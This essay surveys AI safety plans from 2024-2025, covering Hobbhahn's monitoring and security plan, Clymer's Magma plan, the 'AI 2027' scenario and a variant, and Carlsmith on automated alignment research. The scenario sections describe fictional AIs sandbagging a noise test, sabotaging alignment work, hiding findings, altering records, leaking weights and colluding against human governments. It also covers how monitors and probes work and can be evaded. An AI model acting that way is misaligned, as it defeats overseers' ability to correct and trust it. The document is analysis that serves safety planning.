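Until 2026, the forecast measures progress by the length of tasks and the quality of papers. In 2027 the measure becomes whether AI can replace a top researcher, which is a much larger step than the earlier ones. A top researcher also chooses which problems to work on and notices when a project is going wrong, and an AI that succeeds at eight-hour tasks may not be able to do either.

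Hobbhahn argued that no fundamental obstacle to the step remained. He expected that a large initial training run, extensive further training and software that lets a model act as an agent would be enough. He had earlier thought there was about a 30% chance that AI would fail to make good use of extra computing time while answering a question, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models convinced him that this was unlikely to be a problem. He thought an AI might replace a top researcher by the end of 2025.

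### Two conditions and what they assume

Hobbhahn thought a company had to meet two conditions to avoid a catastrophe. By the time an AI could replace a top researcher, the company's security had to be at SL4 or higher. The first AI that greatly sped up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, also must not be scheming successfully.

The security condition comes first because the company's other safeguards would no longer apply if someone stole a model or it copied itself to outside computers. Hobbhahn also wanted the company to protect its research secrets and guard against insiders who might secretly retrain a model for their own purposes.

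Because the second condition includes the word "successfully", a company could meet it with a model that wanted to deceive its developers, provided they caught the deception or prevented it from doing harm. That is easier than proving that a model has the right goals, but it is a less stable basis for research, because the company would be asking the same model to help align its successors.

If both conditions held, Hobbhahn imagined one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States, which would keep their best models from the public and use them mainly for safety research. The models would do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. At the tenfold speed-up in his condition, that would take ten years, so the scenario requires systems much faster than the first useful ones. Companies would act without new laws but would rely on the US government and military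 to help protect the projects.

Without the scientific breakthrough that Hobbhahn had ruled out, companies would have only better versions of existing tools, none reliable enough on its own. Anthropic took a similar view on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, writing that researchers were unlikely to understand alignment adequately in time, and even less likely to know that they did.

He expected no major treaty or law, but thought governments might make some voluntary commitments binding and require outside audits. He also expected AGI to use the same basic design as current models. He left several other requirements out of the plan, including trustworthy company leaders and no war before AGI. If either of these was not met, the plan could fail even if the company carried out every technical measure.

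### The measures he considered essential

Hobbhahn said the measures in the plan's first layer seemed "absolutely required". He compared the whole plan to asking for brakes on a car before considering seat belts or airbags.

Hobbhahn began with a legible and faithful chain of thought. He thought developers had been lucky that current models did so much of their reasoning in plain language, and that they could easily lose this advantage. Meta had developed COCONUT, a method that lets a model reason in its internal numbers without putting each step into words. Hobbhahn wanted companies to give such work low priority. Even in ordinary, lower-stakes uses, he would have accepted up to twice the running cost to keep reasoning readable. One commenter predicted that methods like COCONUT would eventually perform much better than written reasoning. If that is right, readable reasoning will become more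 expensive over time, and a company in a race will be less willing to pay for it.

Another reader asked how anyone could know that written reasoning gives the real reasons for a model's actions. Hobbhahn replied that common sense was not enough and suggested experiments that compare a model's performance with and without written reasoning, or change the logic of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. Suppose a model writes that a train arrives at four o'clock, and a researcher alters one step of its reasoning so that it leads to five o'clock. If the model still answers "four", it probably reached the answer in some other way. Hobbhahn wanted hundreds of tests for faithfulness, and he wanted to know whether training a model to write acceptable reasoning removes bad reasoning or only hides it.

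If intensive reinforcement learning led a model to invent its own language, he wanted the developer to share this quickly and put serious effort into decoding it. He thought governments and other companies would find a strong reasoner much more frightening if its developer could not understand it.

His main defence was to monitor the model's reasoning and actions closely for as long as people could read the reasoning. A small, fast model could check a larger one for attempts to hide a goal, weaken oversight or acquire resources. Companies could add probes, simple detectors that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. Probes need so little computation that a company could run thousands of them with almost no extra computing power. Some goals would show up only across many conversations, so monitors would have to compare conversations. Some companies already use a small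 model to draft text that a larger model then checks. One commenter suggested saving more computation by training the small model to flag suspicious passages as it drafts.

The harder part is deciding when a monitor should raise an alarm. If agents inside a company take a million harmless actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have a thousand false alarms to investigate each day. A less sensitive monitor may miss real scheming. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice, and he wanted every AI company to have a full team for this. The team would prioritize the company's internal agents over ordinary chatbots, since an agent with access to the company's code could do more damage.

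If a company could not read or trust a model's reasoning, Hobbhahn wanted it to assume that the model might be scheming and to limit the harm the model could do.

He also wanted much more research on scheming. He proposed searching 100 million real model responses for signs of it, especially responses from agents. This would show how often scheming occurs outside experiments, but only a company with the data could do it. Researchers would also study whether punishing a model for scheming makes it scheme less or hide it better. Companies would decide in advance what evidence should lead them to retrain or discard a model.

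A commenter pointed out that monitoring helps only if a company stops using a model it has caught scheming, and that a company in a race might continue anyway. Hobbhahn's plan includes preparing a response, but it cannot make companies carry it out.

Evaluations would test how well the other measures work. Hobbhahn expected that testing a monitor well would take at least as much effort as designing it. Most existing evaluations measured what models could do, and he wanted more that measured what they tended to do, for example by giving a model an apparent chance to gain power unobserved. He also recommended demonstrations that policymakers and others who don't read technical papers could easily understand.

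On security, he started from RAND's recommendations and said he was no expert. A company would have to start early on the measures that take longest. He also wanted its security staff to get new models about three months before customers did, so they could use them to find and fix weaknesses.

One reader replied that SL4 was too weak for the rest of the plan, because a project that relied on an American lead would lose it if a leading state made stealing the weights a top priority. Like RAND, the reader thought companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. This is a serious problem for a company-only plan, because foreign governments would want the weights most when the plan needs them to be secure.

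A former Google employee was more optimistic and argued that Google's security was already better than the US government's. Another reader replied that, by its own framework, Google was below SL3. The former employee also criticised RAND's report for focusing on keeping attackers out without considering that the AI itself might try to escape. Hobbhahn's security condition does cover this possibility.

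### Training, research and company culture

Hobbhahn thought the measures in the plan's second layer would reduce risk substantially, but he ranked them below those in the first. One was to improve the ordinary training that makes models helpful and honest. This training had worked better than he expected in 2020, so well that in experiments some models schemed to protect the values they had learned. Hobbhahn therefore wanted training that kept models from resisting correction.

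Hobbhahn also suggested training models differently for use inside a company. A public chatbot has to resist users who try to talk it into helping with a crime, but that resistance could make it less willing to accept correction. A model that only trusted staff use may not need that resistance. He was unsure what training would suit internal agents that work for long periods.

Basic alignment research would continue, but he thought relying on it was too risky if AGI arrived by 2027. Some researchers could apply their best methods to the systems companies were about to use, such as by building the best possible detector of bad behaviour. Others might write a hundred detailed project proposals for automated researchers to carry out later. He had not thought this last idea through, and an obvious difficulty is that people often learn which experiments are worth doing by running earlier ones.

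Companies would also explain their safety plans, including how much risk they were willing to take. Hobbhahn wanted employees to know if their leaders accepted much more risk than the employees did. Outside experts could review the full plan under confidentiality agreements, and the public would get as much detail as possible. He expected companies to tell the public less than he wanted, because they worry about their reputations.

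Finally, he wanted a safety culture that he thought probably existed only in militaries, if anywhere. A company would test models during training as well as afterwards, because a capable model might try to copy itself elsewhere before training ended. The company would use new capabilities for safety work first. Once AI could do most of the work, the company might dismiss its least trustworthy employees and give the rest more computing power.

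Hobbhahn thought no company could reach this standard by 2027. He most wanted to keep the part where leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence. He also recommended planning for a poor safety culture by restricting what most employees could do. Those restrictions might protect the company from a reckless engineer but not from reckless leaders, and the plan assumes that leaders can be trusted.

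### What readers challenged

Akash, the first commenter under Hobbhahn's post, sketched a plan centred on government. It involved finding the people best able to explain misalignment to senior officials and having them practise answering objections. It also involved preparing detailed proposals for a national or international AI project, and methods for checking that countries kept an agreement. The plan also covered what companies could do if a rival seemed certain to win, such as merging with the leader or jointly pressing governments to act.

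Akash said only that the US government's behaviour was hard to predict, not that it would act. A new administration was about to take office, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a plan that relied mainly on government. Writing his own plan had helped him set priorities, and he thought doing the same might help people who work on governance. He did not say how people should divide their time between the two plans.

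Another reader liked the measures but objected to the "doom mentality" around them. Hobbhahn's wording implied that catastrophe would be very likely if a company monitored a legible and faithful chain of thought but had no second line of defence. The reader thought such monitoring alone would very probably prevent the first useful research AI from scheming successfully. The reader also thought a company might get a good outcome without SL4, if only by luck, and that the measures could be worthwhile for reducing risk even if none was strictly necessary.

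Hobbhahn called this fair. He wrote that he had meant that leaving out a measure would raise the risk clearly above what he or humanity should accept, a limit far below certain catastrophe. If each measure only reduces risk, a company that misses one has not necessarily failed. It can compare the measures by cost, but needs an estimate of how much risk each removes. Hobbhahn had listed the lack of such estimates among the plan's weaknesses.

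Hobbhahn listed another weakness that affects the estimates. The plan combines many imperfect safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of scheming, together they miss 1% when their failures are unrelated, but still 10% when they fail on the same cases. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out which safeguards fail together. He also acknowledged that a company unwilling to accept a longer delay might not keep its models' reasoning readable.

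Other readers asked what would happen outside the company. One noted that nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a roughly comparable model, probably without stealing any weights. If rivals could catch up that quickly, an aligned system at one company would not stop another company from building a dangerous one. Another reader proposed that companies use their first capable systems to speed up work on governance, and press for a rule against building vastly superhuman AI. Hobbhahn's plan covers only the period up to the first aligned AI of about human level, before these problems arise.

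### Racing first and stopping later

Clymer (2025) tried to cover more of that later period in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published on 29 January. The plan follows Magma, an imaginary company within a few months of the frontier whose only aim is to prevent AI or a small group of people from seizing power. The plan assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years.

Clymer advised Magma to develop its AI at nearly full speed, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety, until AI made software research about three times faster. Earlier systems would probably be too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and better models would bring Magma money, influence and more useful AI workers. Magma would spend most of its safety effort on warning people about the risks, building strong security and preparing to use AI for safety research. If AI made safety research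 ten times faster for eight months, Magma would gain more than six years' worth of progress, but only if it had already worked out how to check the results.

After that point, Magma should always choose a pause agreed with its competitors if one seems achievable. Otherwise, its choice depends mainly on its position in the race. A company near the front would try to hand research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its human staff. One likely to fall decisively behind would stop competing and use its remaining resources for safety research and public warnings. Clymer called this option "self-destruction".

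Unlike Hobbhahn's plan, this one gives a losing company something useful to do. But it requires a company to race for years and then stop when its technology is becoming most valuable. Clymer admitted that the threefold threshold was fairly arbitrary, so a company that wanted to continue could easily argue that it had not yet reached it. One commenter doubted that a sacrifice by a trailing company would change much. They gave perhaps a 15% chance that the main players would listen if OpenAI, then the leader, shut down and asked others to stop, but thought they would ignore Anthropic or xAI.

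Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, had argued a day earlier that recent developments, including Donald Trump's return to the presidency, DeepSeek's progress and the growing belief that AGI was close, made many AI governance strategies obsolete. China now seemed closer behind the United States than many people had thought, which made it harder to rely on an American lead that a company or government could use to work on safety. Lintz concluded that an international agreement had become far more important, but was unsure whether it had become more likely.

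## April 2025: "AI 2027" and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tries to predict what a leading AI company and the American and Chinese governments would do, whereas Hobbhahn and Clymer recommended what imaginary companies should do. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a committee slows development in late 2027 and people keep control. The second ending is the closest the text comes to a plan, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not want anyone to adopt it.

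### How the authors wrote the scenario

"AI 2027" is the last of many drafts, each written from scratch. Each draft began with the present and projected what would happen next, one period at a time, until it reached an ending. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, informed the story. More than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

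Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, in which he correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, $100 million training runs and broad controls on chip exports. This record is a good reason to take the technical forecasts seriously, but weaker evidence that the team could predict how a president or committee would behave in a crisis.

"AI 2027" describes its forecast as much more reliable up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the early part mostly extends existing trends. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story. From October 2027, the story also relies on guesses about the strategy of AI systems more capable than any person, and "AI 2027" compares this to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

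The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. The hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from the same bad situation. In two appendices, they warn readers not to treat it as advice. In one, they endorse the choice to slow down but not many of the other choices in either ending. In the other, they describe the hopeful ending as their best guess at how humanity could "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They thought its assumptions about alignment were optimistic.

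The second appendix adds that Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless seemed to be aiming for something similar. A footnote says that, in the authors' conversations with people at leading companies, most seemed to expect no need to slow down at all. "AI 2027" asked the companies to write even ten pages on what they were aiming for. No company had published such a text, so the hopeful ending is useful as a written version of a plan that companies appeared to hold.

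Vice President JD Vance, who might one day face these choices, read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios was reporting on the group's later recommendation to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### From faster coding to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to outpace both its American competitors and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company.

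| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, shortly before its successor | 25 |
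| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |

In "AI 2027", algorithmic progress speeds up far less than the AI workforce grows. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times faster than they would with human researchers alone, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 is not very good at deciding which experiments are worth running. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people and achieve a year of algorithmic progress every week. Aschenbrenner had expected automated researchers to speed up progress about tenfold. Both figures are guesses about the same bottleneck, and "AI 2027" calls its estimates highly uncertain.

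China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, when OpenBrain's security is at about SL3. The theft helps DeepCent, but the company has only about half of OpenBrain's computing power and advances at about half its pace. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and later requires security clearances. Aschenbrenner had wanted such vetting, but in the story it harms safety because OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety for fear they will leak information. The vetting also misses one last spy, who passes research secrets to China until August.

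OpenBrain has voluntarily agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public releases as deployment. Its strongest models stay inside the company, so British officials learn nothing about them.

The most important technical change comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain stops requiring its models to reason in words. A written token carries about 17 bits of information. If a model passes its internal numbers back to itself, each step can carry more than 1,000 times as much. This is the idea behind Meta's COCONUT, which Hobbhahn wanted companies to give low priority. Agent-3 becomes more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning. "AI 2027" acknowledges that the first AI systems to automate research might still think in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly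 different and more optimistic".

Agent-4 becomes misaligned through ordinary training. OpenBrain rewards it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks. When answers are hard to check, training rewards claims that look honest, whether or not they are. Agent-4 comes to value research progress and its own influence, and treats the company's rules as an obstacle. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

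The older Agent-3 then finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to their internal workings, though noise should make them worse. This suggests that Agent-4 has been putting some of its ability into sabotaging those tasks. Probes also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. But the probes have raised false alarms before, so the safety team strongly suspects Agent-4 but has no proof.

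### One vote, two outcomes

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help build a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and several governments demand a pause. The White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, amends an existing contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

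*AI 2027* leaves the decision to the committee. It explains in a footnote that it expects Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise that would add safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. By 2028, fear of China has persuaded American commanders to let Agent-5 into the military, and Chinese AI systems have made the same argument in Beijing. In 2030, the AI that controls both countries' chips kills almost everyone with biological weapons. "AI 2027" says people in this story probably lost their last plausible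 chance of control in December 2027, two months after the vote.

The authors think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials want to believe it, and each quiet month makes its critics look more foolish.

### The slowdown as an implied plan

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. The copies now have to write to each other in English, and weaker models can read everything they write. The alignment team collects the lies these models find and uses them to train a lie detector.

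OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. It previously had only about ten people with a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman systems. The enlarged team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions. Their answers contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and has hidden this so that it can shape its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models.

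The team then returns to legible reasoning. It builds Safer-1 from an earlier model, makes it think in English and avoids training those thoughts to look good. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of research by 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same, but it cannot plot for long without someone reading about it in its reasoning. Hobbhahn had been willing to accept up to five times the running cost for readable reasoning. OpenBrain gives up about 70% of its research speed for it, and only after a public scandal.

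Safer-1 also lets the team study how training goes wrong. Researchers try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, see where its goals differ from the intended ones, and try again. By January 2028, after hundreds more researchers have joined, this process produces a model that is transparent and aligned.

| Model | Date | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? | Research ability |
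|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | No | Multiplier of 20 |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | About equal to Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | The evidence satisfies researchers | Multiplier of 200 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Researchers disagree | Superintelligence |

An appendix suggests ways to improve the training, such as making it harder for a model to know when it is in training, having AI systems debate each other to expose lies, and spending perhaps 40% of the training budget on alignment instead of 1%. AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking. The authors estimated that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI.

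People understand each model after Safer-2 less well than the one before. Safer-3 uses a more efficient design that people cannot read directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to inspect it. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, and AI systems write most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues. Even in the hopeful ending, therefore, superintelligence arrives about six months after the vote to slow down, and the people responsible for it disagree about whether it is aligned.

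The delay sets OpenBrain back about three months, since Safer-2 in January is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Hobbhahn's imaginary company would have accepted a delay of that length. But OpenBrain was only two months ahead of DeepCent, and it loses its lead by December. Aschenbrenner had warned that a country with a two-month lead would have to choose between taking the risk and letting China go first.

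OpenBrain escapes this choice by getting more chips. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five leading rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's, which later lets OpenBrain move ahead again. The leaders of the other companies go along with the merger because they get a place in the new project. "AI 2027" predicts that resisting would be a political and legal nightmare for them.

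The government and the merged company also bring security up to SL4 or SL5 by December, though RAND and Hobbhahn had both expected full SL5 to take years. In the story, a frightened government and very capable AI systems help, but the project still has to reach this level of security, and recruit and vet hundreds of alignment researchers, within weeks of a crisis. This comes only months after OpenBrain pushed out staff who cared about safety. A company that wanted to be able to do this would have to choose the researchers and arrange their access well in advance.

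The Oversight Committee expands to control the merged project, with between ten and twenty members, about half executives and half officials, including the president. The full committee has to approve any change to the rules that the AI follows. Every member can also read the others' conversations with it, so nobody can secretly ask a superhuman adviser for help against a colleague. This measure is easy and sensible, but it only protects the members from each other, since the public has no access to the records.

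### Diplomacy in both endings

Diplomats in *AI 2027* start thinking about an arms control treaty in August 2027. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But American officials prefer to increase their lead, and China's diplomatic overtures fail.

In the race ending, China asks again in November. It is three months behind, and its leader, now afraid of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans support talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. This is a month before the date the authors gave for people's last real chance. By then OpenBrain has put Agent-5 to work, so a pause might have failed too, but switching off the chips would have limited what Agent-5 could do.

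The slowdown ending contains a more thorough discussion. In December 2027 the two countries have systems of similar ability, and China fears that America's extra chips will soon put it far ahead. Diplomats consider five options:

- do nothing
- go to war
- pause AI development
- merge both countries' research into one international project
- create an international agency to monitor alignment and military uses

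They choose to do nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location.

Technology is not the main obstacle, because both countries have been preparing methods of verification, which an appendix describes. The simplest is to turn the chips off and let inspectors check. A country might hide some chips, but if it hid 5% of its computing power, its research would run at only about 5% of its former speed. This method is reliable but very expensive. Devices attached to the chips could instead report what the chips are doing, which would allow ordinary uses to continue. Spying is easier to evade, and AI-assisted lie detection would need politicians willing to submit to it.

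The talks fail because neither government wants to look weak, and neither fully believes the engineers who say cheating could be detected. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes a similar view of the obstacle. Companies already save logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could learn a great deal if they were allowed to read these records. This would work well for companies that both governments know about, but it would be less useful for finding a secret data centre. For that case, the appendix relies on the hidden site being too small to compete.

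In February 2028 the president asks Safer-3 for advice. It describes three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race for a decisive victory, or make a deal. The president chooses to race. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is probably misaligned, and ask to examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses, but it runs tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it runs security in the data centres where they took place.

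The AI systems make the eventual deal themselves. In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it does not care about China and offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. The two systems draft a second treaty for the public. It requires both countries to replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI the two systems design to enforce the agreement. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government.

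The enforcement method is clever. Once 30% of a country's chips run Consensus-1, a government that wants to cheat has to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. The two governments have to trust Consensus-1 instead of each other, so the treaty depends on the alignment of the AI systems that write it. In the race ending, this trust is fatal. The governments sign nearly the same agreement in 2029, after both their AI systems have become misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves those systems instead of people.

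In neither ending do people negotiate an agreement before superintelligence arrives. This is a forecast about political will, not an argument that such an agreement would be useless or impossible to verify. Hobbhahn had assumed there would be no major treaty and planned around it. *AI 2027* shows how that assumption might do harm, because governments that put off diplomacy until AI can do it for them have to accept terms they can't check.

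### What the hopeful ending depends on

The two endings differ by two votes. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, but if two members of that majority changed their minds, it would vote 6–4 to slow down. A plan cannot count on such a narrow margin, particularly when some of the voters run the company whose product is under suspicion.

In the story, the same small committee later decides who will control superintelligence. It lets the 2028 election go ahead fairly, partly from idealism and partly because members fear whistleblowers. An appendix says it is plausible that the committee might then gradually return power to Congress and the public, and also plausible that it might keep power for good. Technical alignment does not determine which happens, since an AI that perfectly obeys a committee would also obey it during a coup. "AI 2027" suggests training AI systems to follow the law and refuse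 to help with power grabs, but the committee would have to approve those rules too.

The story also depends on someone catching Agent-4. The authors considered it "very plausible" that nobody would. They calculated that if a company used 1% of its computing power on monitoring, and the monitor needed a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, it could check only a tenth of Agent-4's activity. Agent-4 had also expected the noise test. It deliberately did badly on some other tasks so that the comparison would reveal nothing, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the researchers would use. If Agent-4 had been slightly luckier or more capable, the safety team would have had less evidence and the whistleblower would have had no memo to leak.

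One objection to this criticism is that a real company might do better than OpenBrain. "AI 2027" says a leading company might put significantly more or less effort into detecting scheming than OpenBrain does in the story. A company that kept its models' reasoning readable from the beginning would not need to discover the problem through noise tests. Keeping reasoning readable is the hopeful ending's most convincing recommendation, because it would also have helped before the crisis.

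In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down. "AI 2027" gives a reason for Agent-4 to stay in its data centre earlier in the story. As long as people trust it, it can expect more responsibility and the chance to design Agent-5, while an escape might alert them. That reason disappears once the committee votes to slow down and researchers start to question Agent-4. By then Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker that has been running the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain even uses its help to train Safer-1, believing that it can keep Agent-4 under control. Before any vote, the company would need a way to shut Agent-4 down without its cooperation.

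### A variant with closer rivals

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) explores this weakness. The scenario keeps the 2027 dates but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI systems more persuasive.

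Close competition makes safety harder at first. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability, but it falls behind and eventually gives up readable reasoning. NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. In response, Congress requires companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain uses 3%.

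The rivals also give the government an alternative it lacked in the original story. When evidence against Agent-4 emerges, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has altered its records, but officials conclude that it is more likely than not misaligned and shut it down. They don't have to give up on advanced AI, because Elara-3 looks more trustworthy and can continue the work.

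The shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights. It later spreads copies around the world. It offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. After an Iranian drone attack on one of Elaris's data centres, Agent-4 and the leading Chinese AI propose a settlement to Elara-3. They leave Earth to people and take three quarters of the resources in space.

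The public part of this deal is an arms control treaty. Governments enforce it crudely at first, switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. The economy suffers badly. It takes almost a year to make enough chips that can run only the treaty's own AI. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban on training.

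The commentary to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes two endings its author tried, one without a jointly designed AI to enforce the treaty and then one in which such an AI protected the interests of many nations. The author found problems with both, but was unsure whether this reflected something real or only "a lack of imagination". The author also thought the deal might easily have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch partly because it was easier to model. A commenter doubted that existing ideas of ownership would survive once AI systems controlled resources directly. Their loss would undermine any agreement to divide those resources. The variant is therefore weak evidence that such a deal would work.

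Its account of verification is more useful for planning. The early treaty measures in the story succeed only because people had already worked on them, and writing it led the author to value research on chip-based monitoring more highly. A government that expects no treaty could still fund that research so that it would have something to offer if a crisis changed its mind.

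## 2025: Relying on AI to do the alignment research

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control because AI systems do most of the thinking about how to align their successors. Aschenbrenner and Hobbhahn had also counted on AI for much of this work, because they expected human researchers to run out of time. Researchers call the idea automated alignment research. It depends on four assumptions:

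- People can trust the AI systems that do the research, or can at least catch them if they sabotage it.
- People can tell whether the research is correct.
- Developers set aside enough computing power and time for it.
- The results arrive before AI systems that are too capable for existing methods.

Even if each assumption looks reasonable, all four together can be doubtful. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41%.

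### Carlsmith's case for trying

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these assumptions in detail. He defined the goal as AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He called this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research too, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might manage to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence alone, and it would give them much faster help with the remaining work. This is a good reason to try for the MVP first, but it doesn't show that people can build either. Carlsmith accepted that both might be out of reach, but he thought automated research could still produce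 evidence of danger that would help persuade people to stop.

He also thought that relying on a small number of people for safety research would be worse, because their work would fall behind once AI sped up the research that makes AI more capable. People could still review the AI's work as it appeared and step in when they found a problem.

### Checking the research and checking the researcher

Carlsmith distinguished between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, most people partly work through its claims and partly rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest. Alignment researchers usually have such reasons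 to trust their colleagues but fewer to trust an AI, so they can conclude less from reading the AI's work.

AI can help people check the work itself, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, two AI systems might debate whether a result is right while a person judges, or an AI might break a long argument into steps that people can check separately. Carlsmith doubted that these methods would let a crowd of untrained online workers judge new research in string theory. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human researchers, so the experts checking its work would be much closer to its level of ability.

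To evaluate the process, researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. They might train a model on easy physics problems, see how it does on medium ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on hard ones. Because a scheming model could defeat this test, Carlsmith also wanted ways to read models' reasoning and internal activity.

How well any of this works depends on the kind of research:

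| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | They see whether the number goes up | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Ordinary science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether punishing bad reasoning removes it or only hides it |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

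Research on making AI more capable is largely a matter of improving scores and doing ordinary science. Alignment research includes a lot of both, but it also needs more conceptual work, and people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions. Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm. A company can try again after a bad idea ruins an ordinary training run, but if a bad idea gets into the argument that a model is safe, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

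### His grounds for hope

Carlsmith proposed automating experimental alignment research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. If physicists from other fields could then use the model to reach those results, the checking method would have worked on a subject they could not judge alone.

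He also expected companies to work on the problem for commercial reasons, because a company that wants AI to design products or cure cancer needs to judge work that has no simple score. However, companies might automate AI research first and solve this problem only later, when their systems are more capable and more likely to scheme.

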